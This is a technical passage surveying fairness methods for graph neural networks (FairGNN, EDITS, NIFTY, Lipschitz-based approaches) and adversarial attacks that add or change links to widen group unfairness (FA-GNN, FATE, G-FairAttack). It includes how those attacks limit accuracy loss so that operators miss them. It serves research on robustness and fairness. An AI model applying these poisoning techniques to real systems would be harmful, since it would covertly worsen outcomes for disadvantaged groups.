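FairGNN, the model of Dai and Wang, trains a GNN against a second network called the adversary. The adversary reads each node's final representation and tries to guess the node's sensitive group. The GNN learns to predict the class while making that guess fail:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_\phi \; \ell_{train}(\theta) - \beta \, \ell_{adv}(\theta, \phi)$$

Here $\theta$ are the GNN's weights, $\phi$ the adversary's weights, $\ell_{adv}$ the adversary's error in guessing the group, and $\beta$ sets the weight on fairness. If training succeeds completely, the representations have the same distribution in both groups. Any classifier that uses only them then accepts both groups at the same rate, so ΔSP is zero. Because many people's sensitive attributes are unknown, FairGNN also trains an estimator to fill in the missing ones from the same graph that an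 attacker could tamper with. It penalises any covariance between the estimated attribute and the prediction.

The adversary never changes the graph, so this training does not prepare the model for an attack. According to *Debiasing Graph Representation Learning based on Information Bottleneck* (2024), adversarial debiasing also converges unstably and suffers from vanishing gradients, which can make it counter-productive.

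EDITS modifies the data before training, so any GNN can use the result. It reduces the distance between the two groups' feature distributions, measured as the average distance one group's values would have to move to match the other's. If a feature has the values 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 3, 4 and 5 in the other, the distance is 2, and halving the feature's weight reduces it to 1. EDITS also changes links, because averaging over neighbours can bring back a difference already removed from the features.

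FairVGNN, from Wang, Zhao and colleagues, uses an adversary to help mask the features that correlate most with the sensitive attribute and limit the weights the GNN gives them. FairSIN adds information instead of removing it. As *FairGSE* (2025) describes it, FairSIN estimates the average representation of a node's neighbours from the other group and uses this to neutralise the sensitive information.

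The effect of fairness methods on predictive quality varies widely. Dong and colleagues' 2024 benchmark measured predictive quality by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random true member of the class above a random non-member. Guessing gives 50%. FairVGNN reached 71.2% on Pokec-z, against 64.2% for an ordinary GNN, but FairGNN reached only 52.9% on German Credit, where the ordinary GNN reached 67.4%. EDITS ran out of memory on all four graphs with more than 30,000 nodes. All these results come from untampered graphs, and later attacks widened the fairness gaps of fairness-aware models as well, by changing links or injecting nodes.

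### NIFTY's two requirements

Agarwal and colleagues called their method NIFTY and built it around two definitions. A model is counterfactually fair if changing a node's sensitive attribute, with everything else held constant, leaves the node's representation the same. It is stable if a small change to a node's features or links changes the representation only a little:

$$\|ENC(\tilde{u}) - ENC(u)\| \le L \, \|\tilde{b}_u - b_u\|$$

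$ENC(u)$ is the representation of node $u$, $b_u$ lists the node's features and links, and the tilde marks the altered version. The Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how strongly the model can amplify a change. Flipping a binary attribute changes $b_u$ by exactly 1, so a small $L$ also limits the effect of the flip, and the method uses this to connect fairness with stability.

In every training round, NIFTY makes an altered copy of the graph. It adds random noise to each ordinary feature with a probability of 10%, deletes each link with a probability of 0.1%, and flips the sensitive attribute. The GNN processes both versions, and the training loss rewards it for representing each node alike in the two:

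$$\min \; (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{train} + \lambda\,\ell_{sim}$$

$$\ell_{sim} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[D(t(z_u), \tilde{z}_u) + D(t(\tilde{z}_u), z_u)\right]$$

Here $z_u$ and $\tilde{z}_u$ are the node's two representations, $t$ is a small extra network that maps one onto the other, and $D$ is the cosine distance, which depends only on the vectors' directions. The loss is averaged over nodes. In each half of $\ell_{sim}$, training treats the representation outside $t$ as a fixed target, a common way to stop the model from giving every node the same representation. All the main experiments used $\lambda = 0.6$.

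NIFTY also changes the layers themselves. It writes a layer as

$$h_u' = \sigma\Big(W_a h_u + W_n \sum_{v \in N(u)} h_v\Big)$$

with one weight matrix for the node itself and another for its neighbours $N(u)$. In each layer it divides $W_a$ by its spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. A matrix that stretches one direction by 4 and another by 2 would then stretch them by 1 and 0.5. NIFTY leaves $W_n$ as it is.

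### What NIFTY achieved

Agarwal and colleagues built the German Credit, Recidivism and Credit Defaulter datasets for this study and added NIFTY to five GNNs. They measured unfairness as the share of test nodes whose prediction changes when they flip the sensitive attribute, and instability as the share whose prediction changes when they add random noise to the features. The table shows some of the results without and with NIFTY, in percent or percentage points. GraphSAGE is a GNN that keeps a node's own representation separate from its neighbours'.

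| Graph and model | AUROC | Unfairness | Instability | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, GCN | 74.0 → 70.3 | 21.4 → 1.1 | 11.8 → 4.5 | 41.9 → 15.1 | 31.1 → 12.6 |
| Recidivism, GCN | 86.5 → 81.4 | 9.0 → 0.8 | 22.0 → 13.3 | 8.5 → 3.2 | 5.9 → 3.0 |
| Recidivism, GraphSAGE | 91.3 → 92.4 | 6.4 → 0.5 | 41.2 → 25.7 | 1.8 → 6.4 | 2.2 → 5.2 |
| Credit Defaulter, GCN | 73.0 → 71.9 | 2.0 → 0.6 | 5.6 → 1.0 | 10.8 → 12.4 | 8.7 → 10.1 |

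On average over the 15 combinations, unfairness fell by 92% and instability by 61%. ΔSP fell in 13 of the 15, by 44% on average. The study reports no loss in predictive performance, but in its own results for Recidivism, the GCN lost five points of AUROC and another model, Infomax, lost almost ten.

On German Credit, models often put every client in the majority class, which gives an F1-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 82%. The GCN with NIFTY scored 82.0%, so its F1-score is not evidence that it still distinguishes between clients. Its AUROC of 70.3% is better evidence that it does.

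The GraphSAGE result shows why counterfactual fairness is a weak substitute for group fairness. After the model was trained with NIFTY, flipping a defendant's race almost never changed the prediction, yet ΔSP more than tripled. A flip changes one feature but leaves the person's neighbours and correlated features in place, and these can still reveal the group. On Credit Defaulter, one model trained with NIFTY changed only 0.02% of its predictions when age was flipped but still had a ΔSP of 11.8 points.

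An ablation on Recidivism tested the two parts of the method separately. Weight normalisation alone reduced the GCN's instability from 22.0% to 13.7%, the new loss alone reduced it to 14.0%, and both together reduced it to 13.3%. Either part alone therefore gave nearly all of the improvement in stability. Combining them mattered more for ΔSP, which was 5.9 points with the normalisation alone, 4.3 with the loss alone and 3.2 with both. The normalisation also caused most of the drop in AUROC.

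Agarwal and colleagues compared NIFTY with FairGCN, a version of FairGNN, and with RobustGCN, the accuracy defence that models features as normal distributions. FairGCN was no more stable than an ordinary GCN on Recidivism, with an instability of 24.4% against 22.0%. RobustGCN had a smaller ΔSP than FairGCN on all three graphs, though its design ignores groups. This somewhat supports a shared cause, but on Credit Defaulter RobustGCN's ΔSP was no better than the ordinary GCN's, and on German Credit it varied by about 11 points between runs.

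### Deriving the bound for a GCN

For a GCN one can work out a Lipschitz constant layer by layer. Suppose an attacker changes the features from $X$ to $\bar{X}$ but leaves the links, and so the scaled link matrix $S$, untouched. Let $H_l$ and $\bar{H}_l$ be the representations that enter layer $l$ before and after the attack. ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so it can be dropped from the comparison:

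$$\|\bar{H}_{l+1} - H_{l+1}\|_F \le \|S(\bar{H}_l - H_l)W_l\|_F \le \|S\|\,\|W_l\|\,\|\bar{H}_l - H_l\|_F$$

The subscript $F$ marks the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and the norms of $S$ and $W_l$ are spectral norms. Each layer can therefore multiply the difference by at most $\|S\|\,\|W_l\|$. Over $L$ layers, the difference between the final class scores $Z$ and $\bar{Z}$ satisfies

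$$\|\bar{Z} - Z\|_F \le \|S\|^L \; \prod_{l=1}^{L} \|W_l\| \; \cdot \; \|\bar{X} - X\|_F$$

In a GCN, the scaling by link counts makes $\|S\|$ exactly 1, so only the weights can amplify a feature change. With two layers whose weight norms are 2 and 1.5, a feature change of size 0.1 can change the scores, measured across all nodes, by at most 0.3. A node's margin, its lead for the winning class, can shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the change in its scores, because one score can fall while another rises. Any node with a margin above about 0.42 keeps its prediction, regardless of which features the attacker changed or which group the node belongs to.

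Models that sum their neighbours' features without scaling have a worse constant. For NIFTY's layer the factor is $\|W_a\| + \|A\|\,\|W_n\|$, and the norm of the link matrix $A$ is at least the average number of links per node. That average is 44 in German Credit, so the factor is at least $1 + 44\,\|W_n\|$ even after the normalisation.

NIFTY's stability theorem contains only the product of the $\|W_a\|$. The proof drops the neighbour term because the method rarely deletes a link. But a rare deletion can still cause a large change, and in Credit Defaulter, a node with the average 96 links loses at least one in about 9% of the altered copies. An attacker who adds links makes the omitted term large.

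### Where the bound stops

The bound limits how far predictions can move from their original values, so a model that is unfair on the untampered graph can still satisfy it. A small constant does keep the groups' average scores close if their inputs are close by the measure EDITS uses, which is the average distance one group's inputs would have to move to match the other's. But the decision depends on a threshold. If everyone in one group scores 0.51, everyone in the other scores 0.49 and the threshold is 0.5, the scores differ by 0.02 and ΔSP is 100 points.

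The size of the constant also means little by itself. Dividing all of a model's scores by 100 makes its constant 100 times smaller but changes no prediction, since every margin shrinks by the same factor. A node's protection depends on its margin relative to the constant. Flipping a node with margin $m$ requires at least $m^2/2$ of the squared total change in scores. If the bound allows a total change of 3, the square is 9, which is enough for up to 72 flips at margins of 0.5 but only two at margins of 3. If all 72 flips went in the same direction in one group of 100 test nodes, they could widen ΔSP by 72 points. NIFTY normalises the encoder but not the classifier that turns representations into decisions, so the constant of the whole model can still grow.

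Changed links break the derivation at its first step, because $S$ becomes a different matrix $\bar{S}$:

$$\bar{S}\bar{H}_l - S H_l = \bar{S}(\bar{H}_l - H_l) + (\bar{S} - S)H_l$$

The last term remains even if the attacker leaves every feature alone. For a GCN under link changes only, following it through the layers gives

$$\|\bar{Z} - Z\|_F \le L \, \|\bar{S} - S\| \; \prod_{l=1}^{L} \|W_l\| \; \cdot \; \|X\|_F$$

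which depends on the size of all the features, not on the size of a change to them. In the three-node example from the first section, adding the link between nodes 1 and 3 gives $\|\bar{S} - S\| = 0.5$, half the norm of $S$ itself. If each of Pokec-z's 67,796 nodes has a feature vector of length 1, $\|X\|_F$ is about 260, and the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. Counting only the nodes near the changed link would tighten it, but the link term would not disappear.

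Random noise is also a mild test. If a score is a weighted sum of $d$ features, a change of a given length lowers it most when it points exactly against the weights, and a change in a random direction typically has about $1/\sqrt{d}$ as much effect. That is roughly a quarter of the worst case for Recidivism's 18 features and about a seventeenth for Pokec-z's 276. NIFTY's random link changes are milder still because they only delete links, whereas Hussain and colleagues widened the parity gap by adding them. NIFTY's instability score is therefore little evidence of how the model would hold up against a deliberate attack, and no evidence of whether ΔSP would stay small.

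### Later uses of the Lipschitz constant

Jia, Zhang and Vosoughi (2024), in *Aligning Relational Learning with Lipschitz Fairness*, applied the idea to a different kind of fairness. Rank-based individual fairness requires that if person $i$ resembles $j$ more than $k$ in the input, the same holds in the output. It uses no sensitive attribute. Their method, JacoLip, adds a penalty to the training loss:

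$$\ell_{train} + \mu \, \max_i \sqrt{\sum_j \left\| \frac{\partial Z_{ij}}{\partial x_i} \right\|^2}$$

The derivatives measure how fast each output of node $i$ changes with that node's own features, the square root combines them, and the penalty applies to the most sensitive node. JacoLip uses this penalty as an easily computed substitute for a proved bound that multiplies the layers' constants and their output widths. The penalty measures the slope only at the training inputs, so it encourages stability but does not guarantee it at other inputs.

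The penalty also does not cover the influence of neighbours' features on a node. In a single GCN layer, a node with 20 neighbours gives its own representation a weight of 1/21, so most of the influence on it comes from its neighbours. The constraint would largely not apply to an attacker who controls some of those neighbours.

Jia, Zhang and Vosoughi scored fairness with NDCG@10, which is higher when each node's ten most similar nodes are ranked alike in the input and the output. On a co-authorship network of computer scientists, JacoLip raised a GCN's score from 50.8 to 55.4 with no loss of accuracy. Combined with Redress, an earlier method for the same kind of fairness, it reached 68.2, against 55.0 for Redress alone. These results do not cover ΔSP or ΔEO, and the study does not compare JacoLip with group-fairness methods. Preserving similarity rankings can even conflict with group fairness,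 because if two groups have very different features, it also preserves the separation between them.

*Enhancing Node-Level Adversarial Defenses by Lipschitz Regularization of Graph Neural Networks* (Jia, Zou and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper with the same first author, limits the Lipschitz constant to defend against attacks. There is thus a Lipschitz method for robustness and another for fairness, but they were presented in separate papers and tested separately.

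In *Stable Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), "stable" refers to training. The paper addresses the instability of adversarial debiasing, in which a model learns to mask sensitive features and the masks keep changing. Its method, Stable Fair GNN, constrains a Lipschitz bound so that the weights fluctuate less, and trains on an uncertainty set so that it can drop nodes that the model overfits while optimizing for fairness.

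The bound is tighter than the product of norms in the GCN derivation. That product assumes that every layer stretches the same input by its maximum amount, which may be impossible. For example, suppose two layers have non-negative weights, and one doubles the first feature and shrinks the second to a tenth, while the other does the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 2, so the product of norms is 4, but together they shrink every input to a fifth of its size. A loose bound would make a model lose more accuracy than necessary.

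Chen and colleagues report that Stable Fair GNN beat other adversarial methods in fairness and predictive quality on three real-world graphs. This is evidence of more reliable training, which matters when results vary by several points between runs, but it doesn't show how the method handles tampered data. Juvina et al. (2024), in *Training Graph Neural Networks Subject to a Tight Lipschitz Constraint*, had used the same type of algorithm as a defence, but only against changed features on a graph with fixed links.

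AdaLipGNN comes closest to closing the gap for links. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Optimization-Based Framework for Certifiably Robust and Fair Graph Neural Networks*, derive a bound on the Lipschitz constant under changes to both features and links. Their method cleans the graph, as Pro-GNN does, while regularising the network. In the link equation above, cleaning aims to make $\bar{S} - S$ smaller, and regularising limits how far the remaining difference grows from layer to layer. The training algorithm repeatedly minimises a simpler function that lies above the true objective, and the paper proves that the algorithm converges.

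The abstract reports only that AdaLipGNN outperforms other defence methods on real-world datasets. Although the title describes the model as both robust and fair, the abstract mentions no sensitive attribute and gives no fairness measurement such as ΔSP or ΔEO.

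## Attacks on fairness through links, 2022 to 2024

NIFTY was tested on random changes, which rarely all push in the same direction. Between 2022 and 2024, three research teams each developed an attack that deliberately chooses links to widen the gap between groups. All three attacks widened it on both ordinary and fairness-aware GNNs, usually lowering accuracy by a few points or less. The first, FA-GNN, has no rule for protecting accuracy, FATE relies on the victim model's own training to maintain it, and G-FairAttack explicitly limits how much it may change.

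### Linking opposite groups and opposite classes

FA-GNN, by Hussain and colleagues, is a poisoning attack that only adds links. The attacker sorts the nodes into four subsets by class and group, using the surrogate model's predictions where labels are missing. The attacker's only choice is which two subsets to connect, and the links go between randomly chosen nodes from them.

To compare the options, they use the error form of the parity gap from the first section, in which false positives raise a group's acceptance rate and false negatives lower it. They also assume that, in graphs whose linked nodes tend to share a class, a link to a node of the other class makes errors at both ends more likely, and a link to a node of the same class makes them less likely. The table applies this to links that start from group 1 nodes whose true class is the favourable one.

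| The new links lead to | Class and group | Expected change in errors | Group 0's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0's non-members | Both differ | More false positives in group 0, more false negatives in group 1 | Grows |
| Group 1's non-members | Only the class differs | More false positives and more false negatives, all in group 1 | Unpredictable |
| Group 0's members | Only the group differs | Fewer false negatives in both groups | Unpredictable |
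| Other members in group 1 | Both the same | Fewer false negatives in group 1 | Shrinks |

Suppose each group has 100 people and the new links cause 20 extra errors. If the linked people differ in both class and group, ten people in group 1 are wrongly rejected and ten in group 0 are wrongly accepted, so the gap in acceptance rates changes by 20 percentage points. If they differ only in class, group 1 gets ten wrong rejections and ten wrong acceptances, so its acceptance rate does not change. Accuracy falls by 10 percentage points in both cases.

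Links across groups usually make the groups' representations more alike, but here each new neighbour also belongs to the opposite class. Group 1's good payers start to look like bad payers, and group 0's bad payers start to look like good ones. Hussain and colleagues warn that the same thing could happen without an attacker if a platform encourages contact between groups and the new links happen to follow this pattern.

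They checked the reasoning on artificial graphs of 4,000 nodes, with 1,000 in each subset, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Links between nodes that differed in both class and group widened the gap most. Links between nodes in the same subset moved it the other way, more slowly, and the results of the other two strategies fluctuated around zero.

The strongest strategy weakened again at high budgets. In these graphs, a node has on average about 8 neighbours of its own class and 3.2 of the other. Adding 30% more links gives each targeted node another 6.7 neighbours of the other class, so they now outnumber those of its own. Hussain and colleagues suggest that the attack may weaken because the GNN can learn this pattern, which identifies the targeted nodes as reliably as having neighbours mostly of their own class would.

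### FA-GNN on social networks

The experiments used Pokec-z, Pokec-n and DBLP, with budgets from 5% to 30% of the existing links. The copy of Pokec-z used has 617,765 links, so a 5% budget allows about 31,000 new ones. The attacker knew the labels in the victim's training set, which was half of all labelled nodes. Each result is an average over five runs.

Links between nodes that differed in both class and group were the most effective on all three graphs. They also changed ΔEO and equalised odds, a measure that adds the groups' difference in false positive rates to their difference in true positive rates. Links within one subset had some effect on the Pokec graphs but little on DBLP, where links between nodes of opposite classes in the same group caused a clear shift.

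The GCN already favoured one region on untampered Pokec-z. New links that reinforced this bias widened the parity gap to about 20 points at a budget of 10%. Links that favoured the other region needed a budget of 20% to produce a similar gap, because they first had to cancel the existing bias. It therefore takes fewer new links to make a disadvantaged group worse off than to reverse the bias.

The same links raised the parity gap of GAT, GraphSAGE, FairGNN and NIFTY. NIFTY's gap rose significantly on all three graphs, as expected for a model whose training never adds links. With a budget of 15%, an attacker who knew only 10% of the labels could do considerable harm. Knowing more labels helped the attacker only slightly on the Pokec graphs and not noticeably on DBLP.

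Hussain and colleagues found no significant drop in the GCN's accuracy under FA-GNN and concluded that an operator who checks only accuracy could miss the attack. They measured accuracy after the attack but did not limit the drop in advance, which became later researchers' main criticism.

### FATE: bias as the attacker's objective

Kang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive Fairness Attacks on Graphs via Meta Learning*, replaced FA-GNN's fixed rule with an optimisation, called FATE. It has the same two levels as the general form of poisoning in the first section:

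$$\max_{\tilde{G}} \; b(\theta^*, \tilde{G}) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \ell_{train}(\theta, \tilde{G}), \qquad d(G, \tilde{G}) \le B$$

The lower level trains a surrogate model with weights $\theta$ on the tampered graph $\tilde{G}$, and the upper level chooses the graph that makes the bias $b$ largest. The distance $d$ counts the changes to the graph, which the budget $B$ limits. The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the non-linear function. As in FA-GNN, the attacker knows all links, features, sensitive attributes and training labels, but not the victim's weights or settings.

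FATE takes its two-level optimisation from Metattack, the method used in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019) to make a model perform worse after training. At the upper level, Metattack maximises the task loss and FATE maximises a bias function, as Kang and colleagues explain in the *Appendix* (2024) to their paper. In the same passage, on possible extensions, they note that an attacker could also maximise the loss of one demographic group at the upper level, which would amount to Metattack aimed at that group alone.

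The attack needs a bias function with usable gradients. ΔSP has none, because it counts predictions above a threshold, and a small change in a score usually leaves the count unchanged. Kang and colleagues therefore smooth the count:

$$P(\hat{y}=1) \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_i Q\!\left(\frac{0.5 - p_i}{a}\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gives node $i$ for class 1, $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$, and $a$ sets the amount of smoothing. With $a = 0.1$, a node at 0.55 counts as 0.69 of an acceptance, a node at 0.45 as 0.31, and a node at 0.9 as almost 1. Nodes near the threshold therefore have the most influence on the gradient. The bias is the difference between group 1's smoothed rate and the rate for everyone, which equals the gap between the two groups multiplied by group 0's share of the nodes. Maximising the bias therefore also maximises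 the gap.

FATE then estimates how much adding or deleting each link would change the bias, using a simplified meta-gradient that avoids differentiating through the whole training run. It makes the changes with the largest estimated increase in bias. For statistical parity, it does this in three steps, changing one link in the first and splitting the rest of the budget equally between the other two. Metattack instead recomputes its gradient after every link it changes.

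FATE can also target individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar results. The bias is then

$$b = \sum_{i,j} S_{ij} \, \|Y_i - Y_j\|^2$$

up to a constant factor, where $Y_i$ is the model's output for node $i$ and $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of nodes $i$ and $j$. In the experiments, two nodes count as similar if they have many neighbours in common in the original graph.

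### FATE compared with FA-GNN

Kang and colleagues trained a GCN on the graphs each method had altered and averaged the scores over five runs. They report micro F1, which equals accuracy when every node receives exactly one class. Bail is the Recidivism graph. The FATE columns show results for the version that can both add and delete links, though most of its changes were additions.

| Graph and share of links changed | Accuracy, FA-GNN | ΔSP, FA-GNN | Accuracy, FATE | ΔSP, FATE |
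|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n, none | 67.5 | 7.1 | 67.5 | 7.1 |
| Pokec-n, 5% | 67.8 | 3.3 | 67.9 | 9.3 |
| Pokec-n, 15% | 66.0 | 15.6 | 68.0 | 11.5 |
| Pokec-n, 25% | 66.6 | 23.3 | 68.3 | 12.1 |
| Pokec-z, none | 68.4 | 6.6 | 68.4 | 6.6 |
| Pokec-z, 5% | 68.1 | 2.2 | 68.7 | 6.7 |
| Pokec-z, 15% | 66.6 | 16.9 | 69.0 | 8.5 |
| Pokec-z, 25% | 65.5 | 22.3 | 68.5 | 8.6 |
| Bail, none | 93.1 | 8.0 | 93.1 | 8.0 |
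| Bail, 5% | 91.7 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 8.6 |
| Bail, 15% | 90.0 | 8.4 | 92.2 | 9.1 |
| Bail, 25% | 89.8 | 5.2 | 92.1 | 9.1 |

Kang and colleagues emphasise that FATE raised ΔSP at every budget, while FA-GNN sometimes lowered it. The drop on the Pokec graphs at 5% probably happened because the new links pushed against the GCN's existing bias. The gap would then shrink towards zero before growing in the other direction, as Hussain and colleagues saw. An attacker could avoid this by checking the direction of the bias first. The decline on Bail at larger budgets is a different problem and looks like the weakening on the artificial graphs.

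On the Pokec graphs at 15% and above, FA-GNN opened a much wider fairness gap than FATE but lowered accuracy by one to three points, while FATE left accuracy unchanged. Which attack is worse depends on whether an operator would notice a two-point drop, given a standard deviation of about 0.3 to 0.6 points over five runs.

FA-GNN produced its largest gap on Pokec-z at a budget of 20%, where ΔSP reached 25.4 points and accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Extra errors alone cannot explain a gap this large. The smaller region has about 36% of the users, so even if all the extra errors fell there and changed predictions in the same direction, the gap would change by only about 6.5 points. The attack must also have corrected some errors, such as wrong rejections in the favoured region, which limited the drop in accuracy.

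FATE's own effect is modest. At budgets of 15% and more, it added about one point to ΔSP on Bail and about two points on Pokec-z. On Pokec-z, a baseline that added links at random raised ΔSP slightly more than FATE did at three of the five budgets. At 10%, 15% and 20%, ΔSP was 8.0, 9.1 and 9.3 with random links, and 7.5, 8.5 and 8.8 with FATE. Accuracy was the same or up to one point higher with FATE. On the other two graphs, FATE widened the gap more than random links did at every budget, by 2.5 to 3.6 points on Pokec-n and by 0.5 to 1.5 points on Bail.

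The two-level formula also doesn't fully explain why accuracy survives the attack. Kang and colleagues write in the appendix that the lower level helps to maintain performance because it minimises the task loss. But Metattack has the same lower level and cuts accuracy severely. The lower level describes the victim's training, and nothing in the upper level penalises a loss of accuracy. The argument therefore also depends on an assumption that Kang and colleagues state, that the bias and the task loss respond to different changes, so raising one need not affect the other much. Their results on three graphs support this assumption.

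### FATE on other models, and its limits

The *Appendix* repeats the test with FairGNN as the victim. At a budget of 5%, FATE raised ΔSP from 6.7 to 8.9 on Pokec-n, from 7.0 to 8.0 on Pokec-z and from 8.4 to 9.2 on Bail, and accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. This is weak evidence about effective fairness-aware models, however, because FairGNN was hardly fairer than the ordinary GCN, whose ΔSP on the untampered graphs was 7.1, 6.6 and 8.0 respectively.

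The attack also transferred to a GAT, although the attacker planned it on a linear GCN. At 25%, ΔSP rose from 8.6 to 11.5 on Pokec-z and from 7.5 to 8.8 on Bail. On Pokec-n it rose from 4.0 to 8.5, but with a standard deviation of 7.0.

The results for individual fairness are weaker. At a budget of 5%, the attack raised the bias of a GCN trained on Pokec-n from 0.9 to 1.2, while random links raised it to 1.6. On Pokec-z the bias rose from 2.6 to 2.9, with a standard deviation of 0.7 before the attack. InFoRM-GNN, which is built for individual fairness, had a bias of 1.7 on Bail before the attack and 1.6 or 1.7 after it. Kang and colleagues suggest that its fairness penalty also helped it to learn on Bail, since the links in that dataset already represent similarity.

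FATE computes a gradient for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. On the full Pokec-z, a matrix with one entry per pair has 4.6 billion entries and takes 18 gigabytes at four bytes each. Kang and colleagues used versions of the Pokec graphs with 7,659 and 6,185 nodes, about a tenth of the usual size. A 5% budget is 1,028 links on their Pokec-z and 31,000 on Hussain and colleagues' copy, so the two sets of experiments differ greatly in scale even though both use the name Pokec-z. Kang and colleagues reported the group gap only as ΔSP, not ΔEO.

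### G-FairAttack: a limit on the change in accuracy

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, argue that a visible change in predictive performance is as much of a warning to the operator as a large number of changed links. Their attack, G-FairAttack, therefore has two limits:

$$\max_{A'} \; L_f(\theta^*, A') \quad \text{subject to} \quad N(A, A') \le \Delta, \qquad \left|\ell(\theta^*, A') - \ell(\theta^*, A)\right| \le \epsilon$$

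$A$ and $A'$ are the link matrices before and after the attack, and $L_f$ is the surrogate's ΔSP on the test nodes. $N$ is the number of changed links, and $\Delta$ is the most the attacker may change. Under the second limit, the training loss $\ell$ may change by at most $\epsilon$. The surrogate's weights $\theta^*$ are trained on the untampered graph for evasion and on the tampered graph for poisoning. As in older attacks on accuracy, no node may lose all its links, and the distribution of link counts must stay about the same.

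The second limit applies to the surrogate's loss on the training nodes, not to the victim's accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nodes have a probability of 0.51 for their true class, and the attack lowers each to 0.49. All 100 predictions become wrong, so accuracy falls by ten percentage points, but the average loss rises by only 0.004. A limit on the loss therefore makes a fall in accuracy less likely but does not rule it out, and only measuring the victim's accuracy shows whether the attack stayed hidden.

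Zhang and colleagues tested the limit on a Facebook network. They set $\epsilon$ to 5% of the loss on the untampered graph, and the loss changed by less than 0.5% while ΔSP rose. When they removed the limit and the related part of the search, the change in loss grew much larger as the budget increased.

### One loss for unknown fairness methods

Fairness-aware GNNs are harder for an attacker to imitate with a surrogate model than ordinary GNNs. Nearly all GNNs train on cross-entropy, so a surrogate with that loss resembles most victims, but fairness-aware GNNs add a second loss that differs from model to model. Zhang and colleagues sort these losses into three families. The first penalises ΔSP itself. The second, used by models such as FairGNN, reduces the mutual information between the score and the group, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The third, which includes EDITS,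 reduces the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that one group's values must move to match the other's.

For the surrogate they chose a loss that is at least as large as all three, the total variation between the groups' score distributions:

$$TV = \int_0^1 \left| p_0(z) - p_1(z) \right| dz$$

where $p_0(z)$ and $p_1(z)$ are the densities of the two groups' scores at $z$. For example, suppose each group's scores spread evenly within the lower half and within the upper half of the range, and the upper half holds 70% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. The total variation is 0.40. ΔSP is 0.20, the Wasserstein distance is 0.10, and the mutual information, for groups of equal size, is about 0.02. If training pushes the total variation towards zero, the other three must follow.

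The proof for ΔSP and the Wasserstein distance needs no further conditions. The proof for mutual information needs two. The density of all scores must be at least the product of the groups' shares at every score, and the two groups' densities may differ by at most 1 at any score. For two groups, the product of the shares is at most 0.25. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest difference between the densities on their three graphs at 0.04 to 0.14. The first condition is harder to meet, since it fails for any model that never gives scores near 0 or 1. They therefore also prove a looser bound, in which mutual information is at most the square root of the total variation. This bound requires a certain integral to be at most 1, and they measured 0.86, 0.46 and 0.59.

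A shared upper bound on the three fairness measures makes the surrogate model fair by all of them, but two fair models can still react differently to a new link, so experiments are needed to show whether the loss helps the attack. Zhang and colleagues replaced the loss in a poisoning attack on the Credit Defaulter graph and measured both fairness gaps.

| Surrogate's fairness loss | FairGNN, ΔSP | FairGNN, ΔEO | EDITS, ΔSP | EDITS, ΔEO |
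|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| None | 7.9 | 5.7 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| ΔSP | 7.8 | 5.8 | 10.8 | 10.4 |
| Total variation | 8.1 | 6.1 | 11.3 | 10.9 |

Total variation did best in every column, but it beat using no fairness loss by only 0.2 to 0.9 points, with standard deviations between 1.2 and 2.0, so most of the damage came from the rest of the method.

### Choosing links without gradients

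A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but an attacker has to add or remove a whole link. Changing a link with a promising gradient can therefore do nothing, or help the victim. The problem is worse for fairness because ΔSP has no usable gradient, so a gradient attack must use a smoothed version, as FATE does. Zhang and colleagues state that gradient methods do not guarantee that the objective will move in the intended direction.

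G-FairAttack instead computes what each candidate link would do to the surrogate's predictions, picks the best candidate, and repeats. To respect the limit on the loss, it discounts links that disturb the loss:

$$score = \Delta L_f - c \, |\Delta \ell|$$

The factor $c$ depends on how closely gains in bias follow changes in loss across the candidate links. Suppose there are two candidates. Link 1 raises the bias by 0.03 and the loss by 0.02, while link 2 raises the bias by 0.02 and leaves the loss unchanged. Then $c$ is 1.5, link 1 scores 0 and link 2 scores 0.02, so the attack picks link 2, which adds less bias but is harder to notice.

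Checking every candidate link directly would take a number of operations proportional to the fourth power of the number of nodes. In the two-layer linear surrogate, a new link affects only its two ends and their neighbours, so G-FairAttack can update only those outputs. It also examines only the most influential candidates. Reducing the share examined from 1% to 0.05% of the links considered cut the time by 95% with similar results. The computation in each step still grows with the square of the number of nodes, and the attack repeats the step for every link it changes. Memory is less of a problem because the attack stores only the existing links and the features.

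### Results by type of victim

Zhang and colleagues attacked four models on Facebook, Pokec-z and Credit Defaulter. The table gives the evasion results, averaged over three runs. The attack budget was 5% of the links on Facebook and Pokec-z and 1% on Credit Defaulter. "Regularised" means a GNN trained with a penalty on ΔSP.

| Graph and victim | Accuracy, before → after G-FairAttack | ΔSP, no attack | ΔSP, random links | ΔSP, FA-GNN | ΔSP, G-FairAttack |
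|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, GCN | 80.9 → 81.0 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 8.1 |
| Facebook, regularised | 80.4 → 81.0 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| Facebook, FairGNN | 79.9 → 79.5 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Facebook, EDITS | 79.3 → 78.2 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| Pokec-z, GCN | 67.1 → 67.2 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| Pokec-z, regularised | 66.8 → 66.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Pokec-z, FairGNN | 65.4 → 65.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
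| Pokec-z, EDITS | 64.7 → 64.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
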